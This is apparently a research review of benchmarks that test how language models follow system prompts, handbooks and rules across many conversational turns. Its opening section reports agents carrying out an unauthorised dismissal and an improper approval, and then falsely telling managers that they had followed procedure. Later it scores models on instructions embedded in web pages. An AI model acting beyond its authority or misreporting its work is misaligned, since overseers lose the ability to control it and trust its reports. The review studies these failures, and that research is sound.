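Panavas and colleagues read the records of failed attempts and found that most fitted one of four patterns. In one, the agent acts on a request it finds in its surroundings, despite the handbook's rule about who may make that request. For example, a vice president emails an order to dismiss an employee at once, but the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. The correct response is to hold the dismissal and escalate it. In every attempt the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, revoking the employee's access, requesting final pay and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one attempt it searched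 for the authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

The user's own prompt may have contributed. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, says the prompt also told the agent to immediately complete any actions due "within X days". That could encourage a model to act quickly, although it would still need authorisation.

In another pattern, the agent makes the required check and then acts against the result. One finance handbook required a manager's approval for any item over $5,000. A junior analyst had posted an approval for their own $7,500 expense. Opus 4.8 found the message and correctly identified who had posted it, but then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. Surge AI also uses the case as an example of a model losing track of details over a long task.

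Sometimes the agent skips the check and assumes it would have passed. For example, a pharmacy's handbook prohibited using laboratory results more than six months old in requests for insurance approval. The patient's result was one day too old, and its date was in the file name, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file.

In the most common pattern, seen in nearly every failed attempt, the agent claimed in its final report that it had followed the handbook when it had not. Gemini reported that it had acted "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure", and GPT-5.5 described the unauthorised dismissal as completing required actions. A manager who read only these reports would not know that anything had gone wrong.

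Panavas and colleagues do not count how often the other three patterns occur. They suggest that models treat the handbook as one more source, whose influence fades as the task goes on. The examples fit this explanation, but the benchmark does not test it. Every task combines a long handbook with cluttered files and many steps, so the scores cannot show how much each contributes. A version of the dismissal task with a two-page handbook would help separate the effect of the handbook's length from that of the vice president's order. The researchers recommend enforcing the most important rules with ordinary software, which could block a dismissal until the right person has signed it.

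### System prompts against later requests

Other benchmarks set up a simpler conflict, in which a developer puts rules in the system prompt and a later message asks for something incompatible. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the conversation history and tool outputs. Its 3,538 examples cover nine tasks in three settings. In the reference setting, one user message contains all the instructions. In the aligned setting, they come from different sources but agree. In the conflict setting, a lower-priority source adds an incompatible instruction.

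One example adapts a prompt from IFEval. The system prompt requires at least five sections, and the user asks for a business proposal of no more than three sections for a sweatshirt company in Bremen. In another example, the system prompt asks for the verbs in the user's message, which begins with a request to translate a passage into Spanish. The correct answer is a list of verbs that includes "translate", because the request is part of the text to be processed. Claude 3 Sonnet combined the two instructions and gave the verbs in Spanish.

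The table shows average scores on two of the nine tasks. In the web page task, the model has to process a page's text, which contains an instruction in the conflict setting.

| Model | Format rules: reference | Format rules: aligned | Format rules: conflict | Web page: reference | Web page: aligned | Web page: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 63.8 |
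| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 | 89.0 | 20.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 26.2 |

Llama scored 2.2 on web pages with conflicting instructions, but this is weak evidence of how it handles conflicts. In the aligned setting, where instructions don't conflict, its score had already fallen from 89.0 to 20.3 when the text came from a tool. Without that setting, the 2.2 would have looked like a failure to prioritize instructions. On format rules, 87% of the errors came from following only the lower-priority instruction.

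Stricter wording made models more likely to follow an instruction, whichever source it came from. Adding the order of priority to the system prompt did not noticeably help.

In *SysBench*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) test whether models keep to a system prompt over a conversation. They selected 500 system prompts from online logs, had annotators refine them, and paired each with five user turns. Of the 2,500 user requests, 549 conflict with the system prompt. GPT-4o judges each reply against a checklist written by people.

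GPT-4o's replies met all the relevant rules 77.8% of the time when the request agreed with the system prompt and 71.4% when it conflicted. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 68.9% and 56.5%. These gaps are much smaller than in *IHEval*, and GPT-3.5 did better on conflicting requests than on compatible ones. However, the two scores are not directly comparable, because a reply to a compatible request must also do what the user asked, while a reply to a conflicting one only has to follow the system prompt.

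SysBench also measures how long a model goes without a mistake. Let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if reply $j$ in conversation $i$ meets every rule and 0 if it does not. For $m$ conversations of $n$ turns, the session stability rate is

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{a} t_{ij}$$

A model that fails only the third of five turns gets 0.4, because only the first two count. If it fails only the fifth, it gets 0.8. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 54.4%, and completed all five turns correctly in about 32% of conversations. Overall, 76.4% of its replies were correct. A model with a 76.4% chance of being correct on each turn, independently of the others, would complete all five in only 26% of conversations, so the 32% figure doesn't show that GPT-4o forgot the system prompt as the conversation went on.

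### Newer models

Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 or earlier. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 newer model configurations on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. On average, the configurations followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen3 235B 60.4%. The tasks differ from those in *IHEval*, so the scores do not measure progress exactly, but the best models now handle simple conflicts of this kind well.

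Compliance still depends on the type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but they obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. When the system prompt required certain details from a record and the user's request conflicted with this requirement, models kept the details 68.7% of the time.

Smaller open models are less consistent. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models into those that favour the system prompt, those that favour the user, and those that favour neither. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of harmless instructions that conflicted, such as to write a field name in camelCase and to write it in snake_case. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of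 them. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A model that appears to favour the system prompt may therefore be responding partly to the order of the text.

### TOD-ProcBench

Written procedures raise a different difficulty because the rule that applies depends on what the customer has said. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli et al., 2025) tests this with customer-service conversations. Language models wrote its if-then procedures for 55 kinds of customer request, based on existing conversations between people. The benchmark contains 769 pairs of conversation and procedure, all approved by human annotators.

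One procedure covers returns of clothes in the wrong size. Gold members can return them at any time. Silver members have six months, bronze members 90 days and guests 30 days, but all three can return items later if they have a receipt or the original packaging. If a silver member bought a jacket eight months ago, the model has to ask whether they have a receipt or the original packaging before refusing the return.

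The benchmark has three tasks, which the researchers gave to six models from 2024 and 2025:

- Choosing the rule and the next action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right rule 82.7% of the time, but got both the rule and the action right only 39.5% of the time. The conditions for different actions overlap, so some of the "wrong" actions may have been reasonable.
- Recognising replies that break the procedure. In one example, the agent tells a customer that delivery can take 11 days when the procedure gives seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 76.1% of replies correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A manual check found that 87% of the replies written to break a rule really did so, which means that some of the apparent errors come from the labels.
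- Writing a reply that complies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.3% in English, and Qwen3-14B scored 22.7%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 95.3% is doubtful because the model was also the judge, so it graded its own replies, and it had made mistakes on almost a quarter of the replies in the recognition task. The low scores are doubtful too, because some smaller models failed mainly by not using the required response format.

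### Deciding which instruction should win

All these scores depend on a decision about which instruction the model should follow. *IHEval* gives priority to the developer's instruction because it assumes a public service whose users cannot change the system prompt. For example, a shop may not want its assistant to discuss competitors, even if a customer asks. If Ruth had written both instructions, the later one would probably mean she had changed her mind, and following the earlier one would be a mistake.

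A model might also point out the conflict and ask the user which instruction to follow. *IHEval* counts this as a failure because asking treats the user's instruction as equal to the developer's and makes automatic scoring harder. That makes sense for a translation service, but less so for an assistant whose user has given two incompatible deadlines. In *HANDBOOK.md*, the agent cannot ask the user, but in several tasks the correct action is to stop and notify a designated person. Models rarely mention conflicts unprompted. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions.

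A fixed ranking of sources cannot settle every case. The chain of command in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, but Nicole's amendment and the vice president's order both reach the agent as emails, through the same kind of tool. The agent should follow the amendment, because Jennifer's request gives Nicole's email priority, and hold the order, because the handbook gives the vice president no power to authorise a dismissal. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* points out that someone who may direct a task may not be allowed to change or cancel it, and that the most recent instruction does not automatically take priority.

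The benchmark also has to specify what counts as a correct response to the conflict. McCauley and colleagues found that reinforcing the rule in the system prompt raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the prompt also prescribed a particular refusal, average compliance fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. A model could then follow the rule but still fail by refusing in its own words, so the drop does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

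LLM judges can get the priority wrong as well. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers and tended to prefer the one that obeyed the user when the system prompt and the user conflicted. On examples built from *IHEval*, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A rubric item such as "Does the answer follow the instructions?" is therefore too vague for these cases. For the Bremen proposal, the item should be "Does the answer have at least five sections?"

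## Rules that add up and change over a conversation

When Ruth changes her own rules, the latest version applies, so the model has to keep track of which rules are current but doesn't have to resolve a conflict between them. A model can break a rule because several apply at once or because some were given many turns earlier. Researchers agree that the number of rules affects how well models follow them, but disagree about whether the number of turns does.

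### SEQUOR

*SEQUOR* takes its constraints from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations from 2023. A language model extracted the users' requirements about form, style and structure, and three LLM judges tested each one on 100 tasks. *SEQUOR* removed rules like "Answer in proper English", which models follow anyway, and rules like "Write a creative response", which judges disagree about. The final pool has 1,446 constraints, including "Don't use any pronouns", "Include grammar mistakes" and "All responses must be snarky".

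In the conversations, 200 invented people each ask 50 questions over the course of a day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so only the rules carry over from turn to turn. The researchers ran the same questions under five regimes, two of them at two speeds, which makes 1,400 conversations:

- Single: one rule in the first message applies throughout.
- Tuples: three compatible rules in the first message apply throughout.
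- Replace: a new rule replaces the old one every five or ten turns.
- Add: the conversation starts with one rule, and two more join it at intervals of five or ten turns.
- Everything: at random intervals of one to five turns, new rules join or replace the old ones, with up to three at a time.

The model writes all its own replies. An LLM judge counts a reply as correct if it meets every rule in force at that turn. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model overall.

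| Regime | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 26.1 | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| Tuples | 37.5 | 24.4 | 62.0 |
| Replace, every 10 turns | 22.7 | 11.5 | 44.5 |
| Add, every 10 turns | 65.4 | 40.0 | 93.5 |
| Everything | 27.2 | 9.0 | 48.0 |

The score falls sharply under Add partly because the model has one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. Errors by the judge also contribute. In a check, it rejected 11.5% of the answers that other models had written to comply with a rule. If such errors were independent, a flawless model would score about 88% with one rule and 69% with three. Neither effect explains the decline under Single and Tuples, where the number of rules never changes.

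Comparing Add with Tuples once both have three rules is a fairer test of adding rules gradually. When rules arrived every ten turns, Add received its third rule at turn 21 and had the lowest accuracy of all regimes from then on. Models therefore followed three rules less accurately when the rules came one at a time.

Under Replace, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level whenever a new rule arrived, then fell again. When the rule changed every ten turns, the last one arrived at turn 41. Although the model had had that rule for only ten turns by turn 50, accuracy was 22.7 points lower than at turn 1, nearly as large a drop as when one rule applied throughout the conversation. The model may be copying the 40 earlier replies written under other rules, as in the VerIFY experiments.

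### The sliding window

When a conversation in *SEQUOR* exceeds the model's context window, the test software drops the oldest turns. Under Single and Tuples, this would delete the rules, and the researchers saw some models reach this limit. If rules were often deleted, the decline would reflect the test setup rather than the models.

Judging by the token counts, conversations probably exceeded the models' context windows fairly rarely. Conversations under Single averaged 41,000 tokens, and most of the models can read between 128,000 and 256,000. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose conversations averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length. Perhaps a quarter of them passed 128,000, so the window limit may explain some of its 35.5-point fall. But its score fell by 45.5 points under Replace, where its conversations averaged 62,000 tokens and the current rule was always recent enough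 to remain in the window.

The sliding window can explain only a small part of the results. Gemma 3 27B lost 40 points under the Single regime in conversations of about 31,000 tokens. The clearest evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose accuracy fell under every regime even though the sliding window almost certainly never dropped a turn. Its conversations averaged 20,000 to 34,000 tokens, and the model accepts more than a million.

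### ComplexIF

Xu and colleagues designed ComplexIF so they could vary the number of constraints and the number of turns separately. They took requests from existing tests and had a language model remove all the formatting requirements, which left plain tasks. They then drew one to three constraints from IFBench for each task and had a model work them into the user's messages in a conversation with four to ten user turns. The opening message always contains one constraint, and any others come later.

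GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's replies in ComplexIF's conversations, making up to eight attempts at the final one. The team kept the 2,243 tasks where at least one attempt met every constraint. It then removed some unsuitable tasks and balanced the mix of constraint types, numbers of constraints and conversation lengths, which left 1,245. Programs score all of these tasks. ComplexIF uses the same fixed-context protocol as Audio MultiChallenge, so the earlier replies are the same for every model tested.

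In one task, the user wants a poem and asks in turn 3 for every sentence to begin with the last word of the one before. In turn 4, the user asks for a more elegant version without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule in two of the three transitions between sentences. In the third, it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the whole task counted as failed.

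Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest task-level pass rate, 48.4%, and the 14 models averaged 25.1%. ComplexIF also has 1,471 tasks with requirements, such as a tone or a persona, that LLM judges score. Models met 90.6% of these requirements, but each task has 6.8 of them on average, so the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed only 76.5% of these tasks.

On the tasks that programs score, the average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints met was 33.4%, 40.1% and 37.6%, so it did not fall in the same way. An extra constraint therefore adds another chance to fail, but doesn't seem to make the others harder to meet.

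These comparisons use different tasks at each level. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks the same and added between one and ten compatible instructions to each, all in a single message. The share of answers that met every instruction fell steeply for all ten models, while the share of individual instructions met fell much less. The decline was regular enough that a formula fitted to results for up to nine instructions predicted the pass rate for ten with an average error of three percentage points.

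### What independent failures would predict

If a model meets each constraint with probability $q$, and meeting one has no bearing on meeting another, it passes a task with $k$ constraints with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = q^k$$

Setting $q$ to the single-constraint average of 0.334 gives predicted rates of 11.2% for two constraints and 3.7% for three. The observed rates are about two and three times as high, respectively. The table adds two refinements, calculated from the per-model rates that Xu and colleagues report.

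| Calculation | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Average single-constraint rate, squared or cubed | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Each model's own single-constraint rate, squared or cubed, then averaged | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Each model's constraint-level rate on these same tasks, squared or cubed, then averaged | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Observed | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Averaging the models' scores before squaring hides their differences in ability. If one model meets 20% of constraints and another meets 60%, their average is 40%, which gives 16% when squared. But the models would pass 4% and 36% of two-constraint tasks, an average of 20%. In ComplexIF, this effect adds only about one percentage point.

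The filter for solvable tasks has a larger effect, at least with two constraints. For example, if the model writing the conversations meets a hard constraint in one attempt out of 20, it has a 34% chance of meeting it at least once in eight attempts. The chance that at least one of the eight attempts meets two such constraints together is only 2%, compared with 90% for two easy constraints that are each met in half of the attempts. Among tasks with several constraints, the filter therefore tends to remove those with hard ones, so the remaining constraints are easier on average. This probably explains much of the rise from 33.4% to 40.1% in the share of constraints met.

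About three points remain unexplained with two constraints and six with three. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps and suggest that failures cluster because some tasks make all their constraints harder to meet. Mixing easy and hard tasks affects the arithmetic in the same way as mixing the two models above. Their data support this explanation. Of the 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models answered, 421 were passed by no model and 46 by every model. The filter may add to the clustering, because it also removes combinations in which the constraints interfere with each other.

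When the number of constraints rose from one to three, most models kept about a third of their pass rate, whatever that rate was for single constraints, and the two Gemini models kept about half. These results also conflict with independence, under which a model that meets 41% of single constraints would keep 17% of its pass rate and one that meets 16% would keep only 3%.

### The effect of reasoning

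Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 9B's pass rate from 16.0% to 28.0% and Qwen3.5 27B's from 22.3% to 37.6%. The pass rate of gpt-oss-120b rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. By comparison, going from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion-parameter one added only about seven points. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them. Reasoning also made the Qwen models' output seven to nine times as long.

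These gains make the main ranking harder to interpret, because the researchers ran most open models with reasoning off and the Claude and Gemini models with it on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.5% in that ranking, ahead of Qwen3.5 27B, which would have ranked higher with reasoning on.

### Ten turns or fifty

Xu and colleagues found no sign that longer conversations lower the pass rate. The pass rate rose by 0.53 percentage points per turn between four and ten user turns, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true effect could easily be zero. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as more recent ones. *SEQUOR* found a steady decline, which seems to contradict these results, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

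| | ComplexIF | *SEQUOR* |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4 to 10 | 50 |
| Models | 14, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11, of which ten are open |
| Earlier replies | Prewritten by a strong model | The model's own |
| Constraints | Exact, taken from IFBench | Style, language, format and length, taken from real chats |
| Scoring | Programs | LLM judge |

Conversation length alone could explain much of the disagreement. Under Single, accuracy in *SEQUOR* fell by an average of 0.53 points per turn, or only about three points over the six turns that ComplexIF covers. ComplexIF's margin of error just about rules out a three-point loss, but its scores start low, so a proportional loss would be smaller. Losing 0.53 points per turn from 80% is proportionally the same as losing 0.17 points per turn from 26%, which ComplexIF could not detect.

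Another recent test, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, has the same limitation. Seven models had to keep following one rule while the user's later questions invited them to break it. Their average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. With 175 answers at each turn, the test could miss a real fall of four or five points.

The choice of models probably matters less. Both teams tested gpt-oss-120b, which declined sharply in *SEQUOR*, while Xu and colleagues found no consistent decline within individual models. Still, the best model in *SEQUOR* declined much less than the average, and *SEQUOR* did not test the largest models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which may decline less over 50 turns.

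The earlier replies are a more likely cause. In ComplexIF, they come from a strong model and often follow the rules, so they can serve as good examples. In *SEQUOR*, each model's own lapses stay in the conversation. VerIFY provides direct evidence that the earlier replies matter.

The type of constraint may also hide a decline in accuracy. Most failures in ComplexIF come from rules that are hard to follow even right after reading them. For example, one constraint requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never managed it. Accuracy on such rules starts low, so it has little room to fall. It has more room to fall on rules that are easier to follow at first, such as being snarky or avoiding pronouns.

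The two results are therefore compatible. The most plausible reasons for the difference are the number of turns and the source of the earlier replies, but neither study can confirm this. An experimenter would have to test the same rules over 50 turns, once with prewritten replies and once with the model's own.

### Rules given one at a time

Accumulating constraints can lower accuracy in short conversations too. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% to 40% in ten turns as the set of active constraints grew. If each turn added one constraint and the model met each one independently 93% of the time, it would meet all ten 48% of the time. Compounding could therefore explain most of the fall without any forgetting.

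*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) added up to six rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, to conversations about images. The average share of rules that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet met fell from 81% at turn 1 to 64% at turn 20. A perfect answer becomes less likely as rules add up, but that cannot explain this decline, because the paper measured the share of rules met rather than the share of perfect answers.

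When Epstein and colleagues also repeated all the rules at the end of the input, the share of rules followed across all turns rose by 22.3 points on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 77.1% to 97.4%, so it could follow several rules at once. They conclude that much of the difficulty lies in retrieving rules scattered over the conversation.

Newer models often fail even when they can retrieve the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tested this by asking each model to restate the rule in a separate copy of the conversation. The models could do so in 88.6% of failures, or about 70 of 79. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of those failures but led ComplexIF, so doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

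Unlike in *SEQUOR*, models in *SWE-IF* (2025), a coding test, followed instructions better when they received them over several turns than all at once. The results probably differ because a follow-up coding request changes existing code, so a rule that the code already meets usually stays met. In *SEQUOR*, the model answers a new question each turn and has to apply every rule again.

Ruth's follow-ups are closer to the coding case because she asks for changes to an existing list. If she moved on to a different document, it would help to repeat in one message all the rules that still apply.

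### EvolIF

The tests so far have a fixed length. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvolIF, a test in which the conversation continues until the model has failed three times in a row. At each turn, a simulated user stays on the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one, and may add, remove or change a rule.

In one conversation, the user asks for a cheerful song about a school playground, then asks for the reply to begin with "kids". Later the user requests a description of an Indian restaurant for older readers. When the user returns to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points, the earlier rules for that topic apply again. Programs check nine of the 12 groups of constraints, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three, which concern emotion, style and the reader's age.

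The stopping rule represents a user's patience. It starts at three, and after reply $t$ it becomes

$$P_t = \begin{cases} P_{t-1} - 1 & \text{if the reply breaks a rule} \\ 3 & \text{if it meets every rule} \end{cases}$$

The conversation ends when patience reaches zero. Suppose a model passes turn 1, fails turns 2 and 3, passes turn 4, and fails turns 5, 6 and 7. It has lasted seven turns and passed two. It passed one of the four turns that came directly after a failure, so its recovery rate is 25%.

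The table shows four of the ten models. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the number of turns a model would last if its failures were independent. With a failure rate of $f$ per turn, that number is $(f^{-3} - 1)/(1 - f)$.

| Model | Turns lasted | Successful turns | Share of turns successful | Recovery rate | Turns expected with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 72.9% | 29.1% | 68 |
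| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 69.7% | 27.5% | 50 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 61.0% | 24.3% | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 49.7% | 15.8% | 14 |

Every model lasted for far fewer turns than its success rate would suggest, so its failures must come in runs. An ordinary accuracy score cannot show this. A user would probably prefer a model that makes one mistake every four turns to one that works for 15 turns and then fails five times in a row, although both are right 75% of the time. The recovery rates are consistent with failures coming in runs but somewhat exaggerate the pattern, because they are averaged over conversations and a conversation that fails from the start counts as zero recovery.

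Jia and colleagues attribute the models' limits to the growing complexity of the conversation. They point out that many conversations end around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. The scoring may partly explain the endings around turns 4 to 5, since no conversation can end before its third turn.

A simpler cause of long runs of failure is a rule that a model can hardly ever follow. When a rule required a keyword to appear an exact number of times, GPT-5 complied 90.7% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 80.6% and MiniMax-M2 66.9%. None of the other seven models exceeded 30%. Grok 4 Fast complied only 9.3% of the time, although it obeyed 94.9% of bans on particular words. Once an exact-count rule is in force, most models will fail turn after turn until the user drops it or changes the subject, so a model's endurance depends heavily on the type of rule it follows worst.

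Models can differ in which kinds of instructions they break most often. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of newer models with tools, added instructions to tasks that a reference model could solve without them. On average, models most often broke instructions about the content and format of the answer, about when to ask for clarification, and about procedure, but GPT-6 Astra broke those about clarification only 1.1% of the time.

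Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of three failures is a convention, and real users may be more or less patient. The researchers also tried limits of one and two. They measured endurance by adding up the share of rules met at each turn. GPT-5 scored 7.0 when the first failure ended the conversation and 17.1 when the third did, while Llama 4 Maverick went from 2.0 to 5.2. The gap between the two models more than doubled, but GPT-5 led all ten models under all three limits.

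## Requests given in pieces and the model's own earlier replies

A failed reply stays in the conversation and can influence the next one, which may be another reason failures in EvolIF come in runs. The risk grows when a user gives a request in pieces, because the model may answer before it has all the information and then build on that answer. Some multi-turn tests cannot detect this. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, Han (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, a popular conversation test, once with the whole conversation and once with only the latest message, and it averaged 7.94 both times. In Han's own test, where later turns depend on earlier ones, GPT-4o's scores fell on five of nine tasks as the conversation grew.

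### Cutting a request into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same requests given all at once and in pieces. The 600 requests, taken from existing tests, were for Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, solutions to school mathematics problems, table captions, or summaries of sets of about twenty documents. A language model split each request into pieces, which the researchers checked and edited. The first piece states the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail.

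In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. The pieces are roughly these:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, which is correct given the information so far. The fifth piece adds that eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. To get this answer, the model has to start the calculation again. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, which gives 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the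 extra time.

In the experiment's three main conditions, the model gets the original request, all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, or one piece per turn. The list is a control, because scores would fall there too if the rewording had lost information.

When the pieces come one at a time, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, picking the piece that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it. The model under test is not told that more pieces are coming. On most tasks, the conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out. This slightly favours the piecemeal condition, because the model can make several attempts but gets only one in the other two conditions.

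### Lost ability and lost reliability

The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they got the request one piece per turn, and every model did worse on every task. With the bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the loss. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original request, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 with one piece per turn. Small and large models both lost between a third and a half of their score. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%.

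GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already had trouble when Laban and colleagues split a request in two, and splitting it further made little difference. But neither model lost accuracy when translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each new sentence leaves the earlier translation valid, unlike a new detail in the snowball problem, which changes the whole answer.

To separate lost ability from lost reliability, the researchers ran every request ten times in each condition. Let $S$ be the ten scores for one request, and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ their 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude $A$ is close to the best result, and unreliability $U$ is the gap between good and bad runs:

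$$A = P_{90}(S) \qquad\qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

The researchers then average both over all requests. The table shows their invented example with ten requests, in which the average falls from 90 to 60 in two different ways.

| Results over ten runs per request | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request: nine always pass, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
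| In pieces: six always pass, four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces: nine pass in six or seven runs, one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. On pass/fail tasks, about two passes in ten runs are enough for full aptitude, so if a model's passes on a request drop from ten in ten runs to three, the whole loss counts as unreliability. The split therefore shows that most failures varied from run to run instead of recurring on the same requests, but not that ability was nearly unharmed.

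Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's word choice, did not fix unreliability when requests came in pieces. Going from one to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on whole requests from 17.8 to 2.8 points. With requests in pieces, unreliability was still about 30 points when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

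Because a second run often succeeds, the researchers advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. Ruth could ask the assistant to collect everything she has told it, check the result, and paste it into a new conversation.

### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues propose four causes:

- Models answer too early. On the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the first answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This may exaggerate the effect, because a correct first answer ends the conversation and could therefore count as a late one.
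- They build on their earlier answers. Correct programs were 27% longer when the request came in pieces, which suggests that parts of earlier attempts remained.
- They neglect the middle turns. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turn 2 and 8% for turn 3.
- They write long replies, which contain more assumptions. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. The comparison is between runs of the same request, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap, but a conversation that has gone wrong may also produce longer replies.

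Experiments that repeat the user's information give stronger evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. One version restated all the pieces in a final message, and another repeated the pieces given so far in every message. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| Model | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Pieces, then a full restatement | Every message repeats earlier pieces |
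|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A full restatement gives the model the same information in one message as the bulleted list does. GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points lower with the restatement than with the list, although it had also had earlier chances to answer. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which includes both the user's partial requests and the model's own answers. The experiment does not separate their effects.

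### Replications and objections in 2026

In April 2026, Laban and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) discussed concerns about the paper's dated models but considered its conclusions still relevant.

Newer models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces, at least on factual questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, on 750 questions split across messages. Each question requires combining several facts. On average, scores fell by 17% when models answered from memory. When a search program supplied passages, scores fell by 11.7% if it searched with all the user's messages and by 16.3% if it searched with only the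 latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%. These drops in score are smaller than the 39% drop reported earlier, but they don't show that models have improved, because the tasks differ and the average includes older models such as GPT-4o-mini.

For some search programs, much of the drop already appeared when all the pieces were in one message, because the new wording led to worse passages. Others found the right passages, but the model failed to combine them. The search program that scored best on whole questions also lost the most points. Repeating the earlier pieces almost closed the gap for some search programs, helping them much more than it helped GPT-4o.

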